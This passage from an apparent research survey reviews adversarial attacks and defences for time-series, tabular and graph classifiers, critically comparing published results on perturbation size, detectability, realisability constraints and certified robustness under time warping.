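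Baronov and colleagues disagree with Gu and colleagues, and report that FGSM and its iterative version often leave visible high-frequency artefacts in a series. Both descriptions may be accurate for different data. Fast oscillation stands out on a smooth temperature curve but can disappear in a recording of speech, which already oscillates. Showing people slow and fast changes of equal size on the same series would settle the question, but none of these papers reports such an experiment.

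Gu and colleagues report that SFAttack reduced the Euclidean length of the perturbation by about 17.4% with a similar success rate. In their results, the average reduction was about 21% compared with their PGD baseline alone. But they describe this baseline as a repeated version of the fast gradient method, which follows the raw gradient under a Euclidean bound, so the 21% figure is not a comparison with PGD under an infinity-norm bound.

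The reported lengths are also impossible under the stated settings. All the attacks used ε = 0.25, but the perturbations had Euclidean lengths of 4.59 to 24.12. If ε limits the Euclidean length, even the shortest perturbation is about 18 times the limit. If ε limits the change to each reading, the perturbation of a series of $T$ readings can have a length of at most $0.25\sqrt{T}$, so a length of 24.12 would need more than 9,300 readings. The two-class heartbeat datasets in the UCR archive have fewer than 150 readings per series, which limits the length to about 3.1, but the shortest length reported for the two-class heartbeat data is 10.34.

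The FGSM results are also suspect. FGSM changes every reading by exactly ε unless the gradient for that reading is zero, so the length of the change should hardly depend on the model. But on the heartbeat data, the length was 15.82 for one network and 17.91 for another. The lengths may come from data on another scale. The relative saving could then still be right, but it wouldn't show what happens at a bound of 0.25.

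Low-frequency content is also a poor measure of SFAttack's stealth, because the method filters out low frequencies directly. In one test, the low-frequency component was 2.41 with the filter and 5.39 without it. This difference confirms that the filter works, but it doesn't show whether people can see the change that remains.

Fast changes can let an attacker succeed as often with smaller perturbations. In *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) modified an existing attack by adding a term that favours high frequencies, and tested it on the UCR archive. Against the network InceptionTime, the success rate stayed at about 74%, but the average Euclidean length of successful perturbations fell from 1.06 to 0.74. They concluded that the networks rely heavily on local detail.

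A defender can filter or mask such detail. When Li and colleagues smoothed the inputs of a ResNet18 network, the original attack's success rate fell from 90.7% to 80.7%. Adding white noise instead reduced it to 76.2%, and successful perturbations had to be 2.6 times as long. The attack could adapt to both defences in these tests.

### Tests with people

Only a few studies have asked people to judge altered time series. *ECGadv* (2019) generated ECG perturbations with three measures of similarity: Euclidean length, a smoothness measure and a combination of the two. Most participants found the changes made with the smoothness measure the least noticeable. It received 59.67% of the votes against the combined measure, a small but statistically significant lead. This supports smoothing, at least for ECGs, but none of the three measures was an infinity-norm bound.

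Three cardiologists then classified 48 shuffled traces, made up of 12 originals and three altered versions of each. They gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. The study suggests that most of the changes fell in the valleys of the wave, whereas the cardiologists relied on the intervals between peaks. The test shows that the changes did not mislead the cardiologists, but it does not show that they went unnoticed, because a cardiologist could see an odd wobble in a valley and still give the same diagnosis.

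Wang and colleagues asked 65 volunteers to compare seven pairs of altered heartbeat series. For each pair, they had altered the same original series once with PGD and once with their own method, TSFool. The volunteers judged which version fitted better among other series of the original class. TSFool received 396 votes and PGD received 45, with 14 neutral answers.

This is evidence that people can tell PGD's output from more careful alternatives, but the two attacks were not held to the same perturbation size. PGD ran with ε = 0.3, and on this dataset its perturbations were on average about twice as large as TSFool's relative to the range of the data. The votes may reflect the size of the change as much as its shape. The volunteers also compared two altered series, so the study did not measure how often someone would suspect an altered series shown on its own.

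Wang and colleagues argue that an altered series should resemble its original class, even if that takes a larger change. To measure this, they divide the series' distance from the average of its original class by its distance from the average of the class the model now assigns, after adjusting for how widely each class is spread. A ratio above 1 means that the series is closer to the wrong class than to its own. A person might then agree with the model's new label, which makes it unclear whether the model has made a mistake. Across ten datasets, the average ratio was 1.08 for FGSM, 0.99 for PGD and 0.81 for TSFool.

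### Detection by software

The same study ran four general-purpose anomaly detectors on the altered series. None of them was designed specifically to find adversarial attacks. The table shows their results for PGD, followed by F1 scores for two attacks that made smaller changes:

| Detector | PGD, precision | PGD, recall | PGD, F1 | Carlini–Wagner, F1 | TSFool, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
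| Isolation forest | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| LSTM detector | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

PGD was the easiest attack to detect, with a recall of 49% to 71%, but precision never exceeded 28%, so most alarms were false. Perturbation size probably explains much of the difference between attacks. On average, PGD's perturbations were more than four times as large as those of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

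Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, instead train a separate network to detect each attack, using equal numbers of normal and attacked series. They use the network's error rate to measure how well the attack is hidden. This is a stricter test than using a general anomaly detector, because the network learns the traces of one particular attack. But the error rate also depends on the network and its training data, so a high rate may mean that the attack is well hidden or that the network is a weak detector.

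Testing on equal numbers of attacked and normal windows also makes detection look easier than it would be in use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacked windows and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal ones. On a balanced test set, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one window in 1,000 is attacked, every 1,000 windows produce an average of about 50 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms are correct.

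A smaller bound usually helps the attacker avoid detection. ReLATE+, the screening system described earlier, missed far more attacks at ε = 0.01 than at 0.1. But the bound applies to each reading separately, and a detector can also use relations between readings. For example, conflicting values for the same timestamp in overlapping windows reveal tampering at any ε.

Comparing nearby sensors provides a similar check. Two of the pipe sensors in the background section report pressures of 0.9 and 0.8. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can raise both readings by 0.1, which leaves their difference at 0.1. Raising the first and lowering the second increases the difference to 0.3. Both changes are inside the ε-ball, but the second would stand out if the difference normally stays near 0.1.

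Physical rules work the same way. If water flows into a tank at 2 cubic metres per hour and out at 1, the volume should rise by 1 cubic metre per hour. An alternating change to the level reading breaks this rule at every step. A constant shift breaks it only when the shift starts, so detecting it later would require a check on absolute values, such as a second level gauge.

Each of these checks shrinks the set of perturbations the attacker can use. A perturbation must lie in the ε-ball and also keep the detector's score below its threshold, so the worst possible damage can only fall or stay the same. How much it falls depends on the model. For example, if a linear model has 100 weights of 1 and ε = 0.1, an attacker who faces no check can shift the model's score by 10. If a check forces the perturbation to average zero, the attacker cannot shift the score at all. But if the weights alternate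 between +1 and −1, a perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 with matching signs passes the check and still shifts the score by 10.

### Unnoticeability tests on graphs

People cannot inspect a large graph by eye, so researchers use statistical tests to define an unnoticeable change. Zügner and colleagues proposed two such tests for their attack, Nettack, and also limited the number of changes.

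The first test counts the edges at each node. In many real networks, these counts roughly follow a power law, with most nodes having few edges and a few having very many. The test fits one power law to the original and altered graphs together, then a separate one to each, and compares how well the single fit and the separate fits explain the data. The altered graph passes only if the test statistic is below 0.004. This threshold is very strict, since two samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the time.

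PGD on node features always passes this test because it doesn't change any edges, so the test can't show whether a feature attack is noticeable.

The second test checks which features appear together. It applies to binary features, such as whether a paper contains a word. Removing a word always passes, but the attack may add one only if it has appeared often enough with words that the paper already contains. The test pictures a walker who picks one of the paper's existing words at random and then moves to a random word that has appeared with it somewhere in the data. The probability of reaching the new word $i$ is

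$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j},$$

where $S_u$ is the set of words in paper $u$, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have appeared together, and $d_j$ is the number of words that have appeared with $j$. The probability must be more than half the highest value it could take.

Suppose a paper contains two words, one that has appeared with four others and one that has appeared with ten. A new word that has appeared with both has the maximum probability, $(1/4 + 1/10)/2 = 0.175$, and the threshold is half of that, 0.0875. A word that has appeared only with the first has a probability of 0.125 and passes, while one that has appeared only with the second has a probability of 0.05 and fails. The test gives less weight to common words because they appear with many others.

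The test affected which words Nettack changed most often. For papers on neural networks, these included "probabilistic" and "bayesian" with the test, and "david" and "efforts" without it.

Both tests are rules for the attacker. A defender may not be able to run them, because they compare the altered graph with the original and the defender may have only the altered one. The tests also don't limit how much a node may differ from its neighbours, so a node could gain common, plausible words and still look out of place among the papers it cites.

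### Distance under time warping

Norms compare two series reading by reading, so a small delay can produce a large norm. The series $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$ contain the same pulse one step apart, but their difference has an infinity norm of 1, the full height of the pulse.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows the time axis to stretch before it compares the values. It matches every reading in one series to one or more in the other, keeps them in order, and requires the first readings to match each other and the last readings to match each other. Among all such alignments $\pi$, it chooses the one with the smallest total difference:

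$$\mathrm{DTW}(x, x') = \min_{\pi}\sqrt{\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}(x_i - x'_j)^2}.$$

For the two pulses, DTW matches the peaks to each other and the zeros to zeros, so the distance is 0. The DTW distance is never larger than the Euclidean distance, because DTW can always match each reading to the reading at the same time in the other series.

The DTW distance produced by a perturbation also depends on the series. On a flat series of 100 readings, a constant shift of 0.1 has a DTW distance of 1.0, the same as its Euclidean length. On a series that rises by 0.1 at each reading, adding 0.1 is equivalent to moving the series by one step in time. DTW can align everything except the two ends, so the distance is only about 0.14.

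Wang and colleagues also used DTW to measure how noticeable an attack is. On the heartbeat data, the average distance from the original was 1.17 for PGD and 0.64 for TSFool. But a small DTW distance doesn't guarantee that a change is harmless or hard to see. Stretching time can leave the DTW distance small while changing the intervals between heartbeats, which the cardiologists in *ECGadv* appeared to use for their diagnoses.

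### Certificates under time warping

A certificate for an ordinary norm does not cover these delays. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first certified defence for anomaly detectors under DTW.

The method starts with randomised smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the window 1,000 times, scores each noisy copy and uses the median score. If the input then moves by a Euclidean distance of $r$, the new median must lie between the $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ percentiles of the scores from before the move, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $r = \sigma$, these are about the 16th and 84th percentiles. If both percentiles are on the same side of the threshold, no change of size $r$ can alter the decision.

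The next step converts this Euclidean radius into a DTW radius. Around each reading, the method finds the highest and lowest values of the original series within four time steps. These form an envelope, and the converted certificate has to cover everything inside it, because the lower bound on DTW that the method uses is zero there. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance from reading $i$ to the farther edge of the envelope, $R$ the Euclidean length of all these distances together and $M$ the largest of them. The certified DTW radius is

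$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M \quad \text{if } r > R,$$

and zero otherwise.

For a window of 50 readings and a Euclidean radius of 1, $R$ is 0.71 and the DTW radius is 0.61 when every $\Delta_i$ is 0.1. When every $\Delta_i$ is 0.2, $R$ rises to 1.41 and there is no certificate. The method therefore works best where the series is nearly flat. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, who found weaker guarantees on datasets with many channels and more variation.

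With σ = 0.5, the share of windows with a certificate ranged from 10.56% to 99.86% across the combinations of dataset and detector. The average radius ranged from 0.011 to 0.351. For a window of 50 readings from one sensor, a radius of 0.351 also covers any infinity-norm perturbation of up to about 0.05 per reading, because the DTW distance is never larger than the Euclidean distance.

Some of the largest reported radii are doubtful. With 1,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.5 and the stated confidence of 99.9%, the formulas give a radius of at most about 1.23, even for a perfectly flat window. The results include radii of up to 2.35, so either some settings differed from those stated or the calculation contains an error.

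A certificate also guarantees only that a decision will stay the same, not that it is right. The detector COUTA had the highest certified share, 99.86%, on credit card data, but smoothing had reduced its F1 score there from 0.192 to 0.003, which made it almost useless for finding anomalies. A detector on water data did better, with certificates for 99.46% of windows and an F1 score that stayed at about 0.51.

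Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with perturbations of up to 1.0 in DTW distance, beyond most of the certified radii. On one dataset, the attack reduced its F1 score from 0.682 to 0.084 without a defence. The score was 0.761 with an existing defence certified for ordinary norms and 0.948 with the new one. They attribute the improvement to DTW, but the DTW radius is calculated after the smoothed detector has made its decision and does not change it. The improvement must come from other differences between the defences, such as the use of the median or the step that removes noise before scoring.

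## Features that cannot take arbitrary values: tables, words and counts

A perturbation is realisable if it yields data that could exist and that the attacker could produce. Whether a change is realisable, whether it is small and whether anyone would notice it are separate questions. Each of these changes to a loan application passes one test and fails the other two:

- Changing a yes-or-no field from 0 to 0.1 is small, but no form allows that answer and a basic validity check would reject it.
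- Changing an applicant's age from 30 to 50 might go unnoticed, because the new record looks ordinary. But the change is large, and the applicant cannot make it if the lender copies the age from an identity document.
- Paying off a large debt the day before applying is realisable, but the change is large and a loan officer would probably ask about it.

Almost any combination of pixel values is still an image, but tables have stricter rules. Some features cannot change, some must be whole numbers or categories, and some depend on others. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues have studied attacks under such rules since their 2021 paper, *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. In their loan data, for example, the amount, interest rate and term determine the monthly instalment. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months must have an instalment of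 about 332, so an attack that changes only the interest rate creates an impossible record.

### A PGD step on a loan record

Suppose a lender's model uses four features, scaled to run from 0 to 1: age (20 to 80), yearly income (0 to 100,000), whether the applicant owns a home, and the ratio of yearly debt payments to income. Their weights are 1, 1, 2 and −4, and the model approves any application with a positive score. One applicant is 40, earns 40,000, rents and pays 16,000 a year on debts. The table shows a sign step with ε = 0.1, followed by the smallest repair that makes the record possible:

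| | Original | After the step | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 | 46 | 40 |
| Income | 40,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Owns a home | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Score | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Decision | Reject | Approve | Reject |

The step gives a fractional answer to the home question and sets the ratio to 0.30, although 16,000 divided by 50,000 is 0.32. Correcting both values and restoring the age undoes the attack. No other realisable record in the ε-ball does better, even if the applicant can raise the recorded income by 10,000.

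The ball also leaves out the record with the home answer changed from 0 to 1. That change raises the score by 2, which is enough for approval, but it exceeds the bound of 0.1.

### Ways to respect the rules

The simplest remedy is to set a separate bound for each feature. A bound of zero keeps the age unchanged, but separate bounds cannot keep the ratio consistent with the income. They also fail for the yes-or-no field, because a bound below 1 rules out the other answer and a bound of 1 allows every fraction in between.

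An attack can also use fractions and round them at the end. Many models store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so rounding sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to zero. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested how much rounding weakens attacks on a network traffic classifier. The classifier is built from decision trees and has no usable gradient, so they used attacks that only query the model. With rounding, the share of predictions changed fell from 81.8% to 42.9% for the HopSkipJump attack and from 68.8% to 9.4% for Boundary Attack. Without rounding, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in fields that allow only 0 or 1.

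A solver can handle rules that rounding cannot, by searching for a valid record near the attack's result. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes CaFA, which finds rules in the data, runs a version of PGD for tables, and then uses a solver to correct any broken rules. Finding rules automatically saves experts time, but some of the rules may be coincidences in the data that a real record could break.

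Penalties bring the rules into the search itself. In the constrained PGD (C-PGD) of Simonetto and colleagues, the attack maximises

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}_i(x+\delta),$$

where each penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule. For a rule $a = b$ the penalty is $|a-b|$, and for $a \le b$ it is $\max(0, a-b)$. If either of two rules is enough, the attack uses the smaller penalty.

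The difficulty is choosing how heavily to penalise a broken rule. In the loan example, lowering the ratio by 0.01 without changing the income raises the score by 0.04 but adds a penalty of only 0.01, so an attack that maximises the score minus the penalty would break the rule. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) gives the penalties explicit multipliers, so that some rules can count more than others.

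The attack can also repair the record after every step, for instance by recalculating the ratio from the new income. This is easy when a rule gives a formula for one feature, but it doesn't correct the direction of the step. Suppose the weight on income were −1. The attack would lower the income, because the gradient is computed as if the ratio did not depend on income. But raising the income would increase the score, since the lower ratio would more than offset the negative weight. Computing the gradient through the formula for the ratio would avoid this mistake, as it does for the scaling of time series.

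### Constrained PGD and search-based attacks

Simonetto and colleagues compared these approaches in 2021 on neural networks for loan applications and botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers). MoEvA2, their search-based attack, is a genetic algorithm. It repeatedly combines and alters candidate records, and keeps those that best fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules. The table gives percentages of the original records:

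| Data and attack | Obeys the rules | Fools the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, plain PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| Loans, PGD and solver | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Loans, C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| Loans, MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| Botnets, plain PGD | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Botnets, PGD and solver | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Botnets, C-PGD | 0.00 | 17.57 | 0.00 |
| Botnets, MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

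On the botnet data, plain PGD fooled the network every time but never produced a valid record. After the solver made every record valid, none fooled the network any longer. C-PGD also failed, probably because the data have 360 rules relating features to one another and the gradients of so many penalties conflict.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) improved the gradient attack with CAPGD, which takes its step-size rule and momentum from Auto-PGD, repairs the record after each step, and starts from both the original record and a random point. A combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses the slower MoEvA2 only on records where CAPGD fails. The table shows robust accuracy for several neural networks designed for tabular data. An invalid record counts as a failed attack.

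| Data and model | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

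CAPGD reduced accuracy more than MoEvA2 in ten of the 20 combinations of data and model, less in eight, and equally in two. It took 1 to 9 seconds per run, while MoEvA2 usually took more than a minute. But CAPGD had no effect on any of the five botnet models, so all five would have appeared robust in a test that used only gradients. Running the MoEvA2 search for longer reduced the accuracy of two more of these models to zero.

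Both studies used a Euclidean bound because their data mix numbers with categories. The results therefore show how the rules affect gradient attacks in general, not how well PGD performs under an infinity-norm bound.

Later work uses "constrained" loosely. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies CAPGD and CAA to large pretrained models for tables. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also describes its attack as constrained PGD, but it leaves out the full repair step and relies on box limits, so it can still break rules between features. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports a method that fools a loan model as often as earlier constrained attacks, with much smaller violations. But it measures the sum of squared violations, and a strict validity check would reject a record for even a small violation.

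Rules can also serve as a defence. In a 2021 study, Simonetto and colleagues added features that indicate whether exactly one of two other features is above its average, and rejected any record whose added features were wrong. On the loan network, this reduced C-PGD's success rate from 9.85% to zero and MoEvA2's from 97.48% to 80.43%.

### Why Nettack flips words

Suppose a paper in a citation graph has the binary word features $(1, 0, 1, 0, 0)$, and the gradient of a wrong class's lead over the true class is

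$$(0.5,\ 0.3,\ -0.4,\ 0.02,\ -0.01).$$

With ε = 0.1 and clipping to the valid range, PGD produces $(1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0)$. No paper has these features, and rounding them restores the paper's original features. The same happens for any ε below 0.5.

The attacker can only add or remove whole words. The first word has the largest gradient, but the paper already contains it. Of the possible changes, removing the third word raises the wrong class's lead by 0.4, and adding the second raises it by 0.3. These effects are exact in the linear surrogate that Zügner and colleagues use, so Nettack can score each possible flip and choose the best. Nettack limits the number of flips because an infinity-norm bound is as useless for words as for edges.

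Gradients can still help to rank the flips. But the attack can't make part of a flip, and in a nonlinear model the effect of a whole flip may differ from what the gradient predicts.

### Turning an optimised vector back into text

A valid list of words still has to be turned into a paper. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that inject new nodes into graphs where every node has a text. In one test, a language model turned each text into an embedding, a vector of numbers with a Euclidean length of 1. The attack used PGD to optimise the new nodes' embeddings, projecting them back to length 1 after each step, and then used a second model to turn the embeddings into text.

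The table gives the accuracy of a GCN. The last column gives the results with an added term that keeps the new embeddings similar to those of real texts.

| Dataset | No attack | Optimised vectors | Converted to text | Converted, with similarity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.2% | 31.1% | 71.4% | 65.8% |
| CiteSeer | 75.9% | 21.5% | 69.4% | 65.1% |
| PubMed | 87.9% | 38.3% | 59.0% | 58.6% |

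The vectors alone reduced accuracy on Cora by 56 points, but the texts reduced it by 16. Without the similarity term, the embeddings of the finished texts had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.14 with the intended vectors (1 means the same direction). The similarity term raised this to between 0.56 and 0.67, but the texts were still incoherent. The comparison may slightly exaggerate how much weaker the texts are, because the vector results come from the best of five ways to place the new nodes, while the text results all use one of them, MetaGIA.

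Asking a language model to write misleading papers directly gave readable texts but did little damage. Accuracy on Cora never fell below 80%.

A third method worked better because it stayed within the valid set from the start. It used gradients to choose which words a new node should contain, then asked a language model to write text containing them. When the classifier also used word features, this reduced accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to about 48%. Asking for more words made the attack stronger in theory, but the language model left more of them out. Lei and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3 model, so newer models might be able to include more words.

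The defender can also change how the text is represented. When the classifier used embeddings instead of word features, the same kind of attack left accuracy on Cora at about 78%. On PubMed, a language model that classified each paper from its own text was 89.8% accurate, and injected nodes cannot affect such a classifier because it ignores a paper's neighbours.

Newer attacks mostly avoid optimising a continuous vector. *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) trains a program to choose a new node's features one at a time, within a budget, and rewards it when a choice increases the target's loss. This produces valid word lists, but not texts that contain those words. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) uses an evolutionary search that chooses the new nodes' edges and draws their features from those of real nodes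 in a chosen class. If the attack copies a real node's whole vector, a matching text already exists, although a duplicate might be easy to detect. GRAPHTEXTACK adds its nodes before training, so its results concern poisoning, not evasion.

### Is an impossible attack still a useful worst case?

Researchers sometimes defend unrealisable attacks by arguing that they test more than a real attacker could do. This argument works for certificates, because if no point in the ε-ball changes a model's prediction, no realisable point in the ball does either. But a certificate does not cover realisable changes outside the ball, such as changing the home answer in the loan example.

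Ignoring the rules gives a less reliable upper limit for attacks, because a search can miss the worst case. On the loan data, plain PGD ignored every rule and fooled the network on 22.2% of records, but MoEvA2 found valid adversarial records for 97.5%. A developer who treated the PGD result as an upper limit would have greatly underestimated the danger.

Counting only valid results doesn't solve the problem. Silva and colleagues gave unrealistic records very little weight, which reduced HopSkipJump's score from 81.8% to 0.12%. The rounded version of HopSkipJump still changed 42.9% of predictions, and an attack designed for tables changed 89.2%. Testing with the unrounded attack therefore overestimated the danger from its own records, but still underestimated the danger from realistic ones.

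An unconstrained attack also does not reliably show which model is more robust. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found no relation between robustness to unconstrained and constrained attacks among models with standard training. After adversarial training with added synthetic data, it found a linear relation for three of the five model designs.

The case for using impossible examples in training is stronger, but it depends on the data. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained models on unrealistic examples and then tested them with realistic attacks. For botnets and malware, the unrealistic examples came from PGD. For film reviews, they came from an attack that misspells words, and the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms. The table shows accuracy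 under the realistic attack:

| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnets (Neris) | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

None of the botnet examples that PGD generated satisfied the rules for valid data, but training on them worked as well as training on valid examples. PGD and the attack that generated the valid examples both changed the number of bytes sent from one port more than any other feature. Their perturbations also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88.

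For malware, the similarity was only 0.39. PGD moved a file's features by an average of 0.02 times the distance to the nearest harmless file, while the realistic attack moved them by 42 times that distance. Training within a small ball was unlikely to prepare the model for changes so far outside it, and using four times as many examples didn't help. PGD was also at a disadvantage because its examples came from a neural network, while the model under attack was a random forest.

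Training on one attack can also help much less than training on another, even when their directions are similar. The directions of the two attacks on film reviews had a similarity of 0.89, but training on misspellings gave only about a third of the benefit of training on synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the misspelled reviews covered a smaller part of the model's internal representation.

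The 2024 tests with CAA also gave mixed results. Training on plain PGD examples raised TabTransformer's accuracy under CAA from 8.9% to 56.7% on phishing data, but raised VIME's only from 50.3% to 52.1% on intensive-care data. It also reduced STG's accuracy on unaltered loan applications from 66.4% to 15.6%.

Speed is the main reason to try unrealisable examples first. In the malware study, PGD took about 0.002 seconds per example. The realistic attack, which ran each altered program to check that it still worked, took 45 seconds. A developer can therefore quickly generate PGD examples to train on, but needs some realistic ones to find out whether the training helped.
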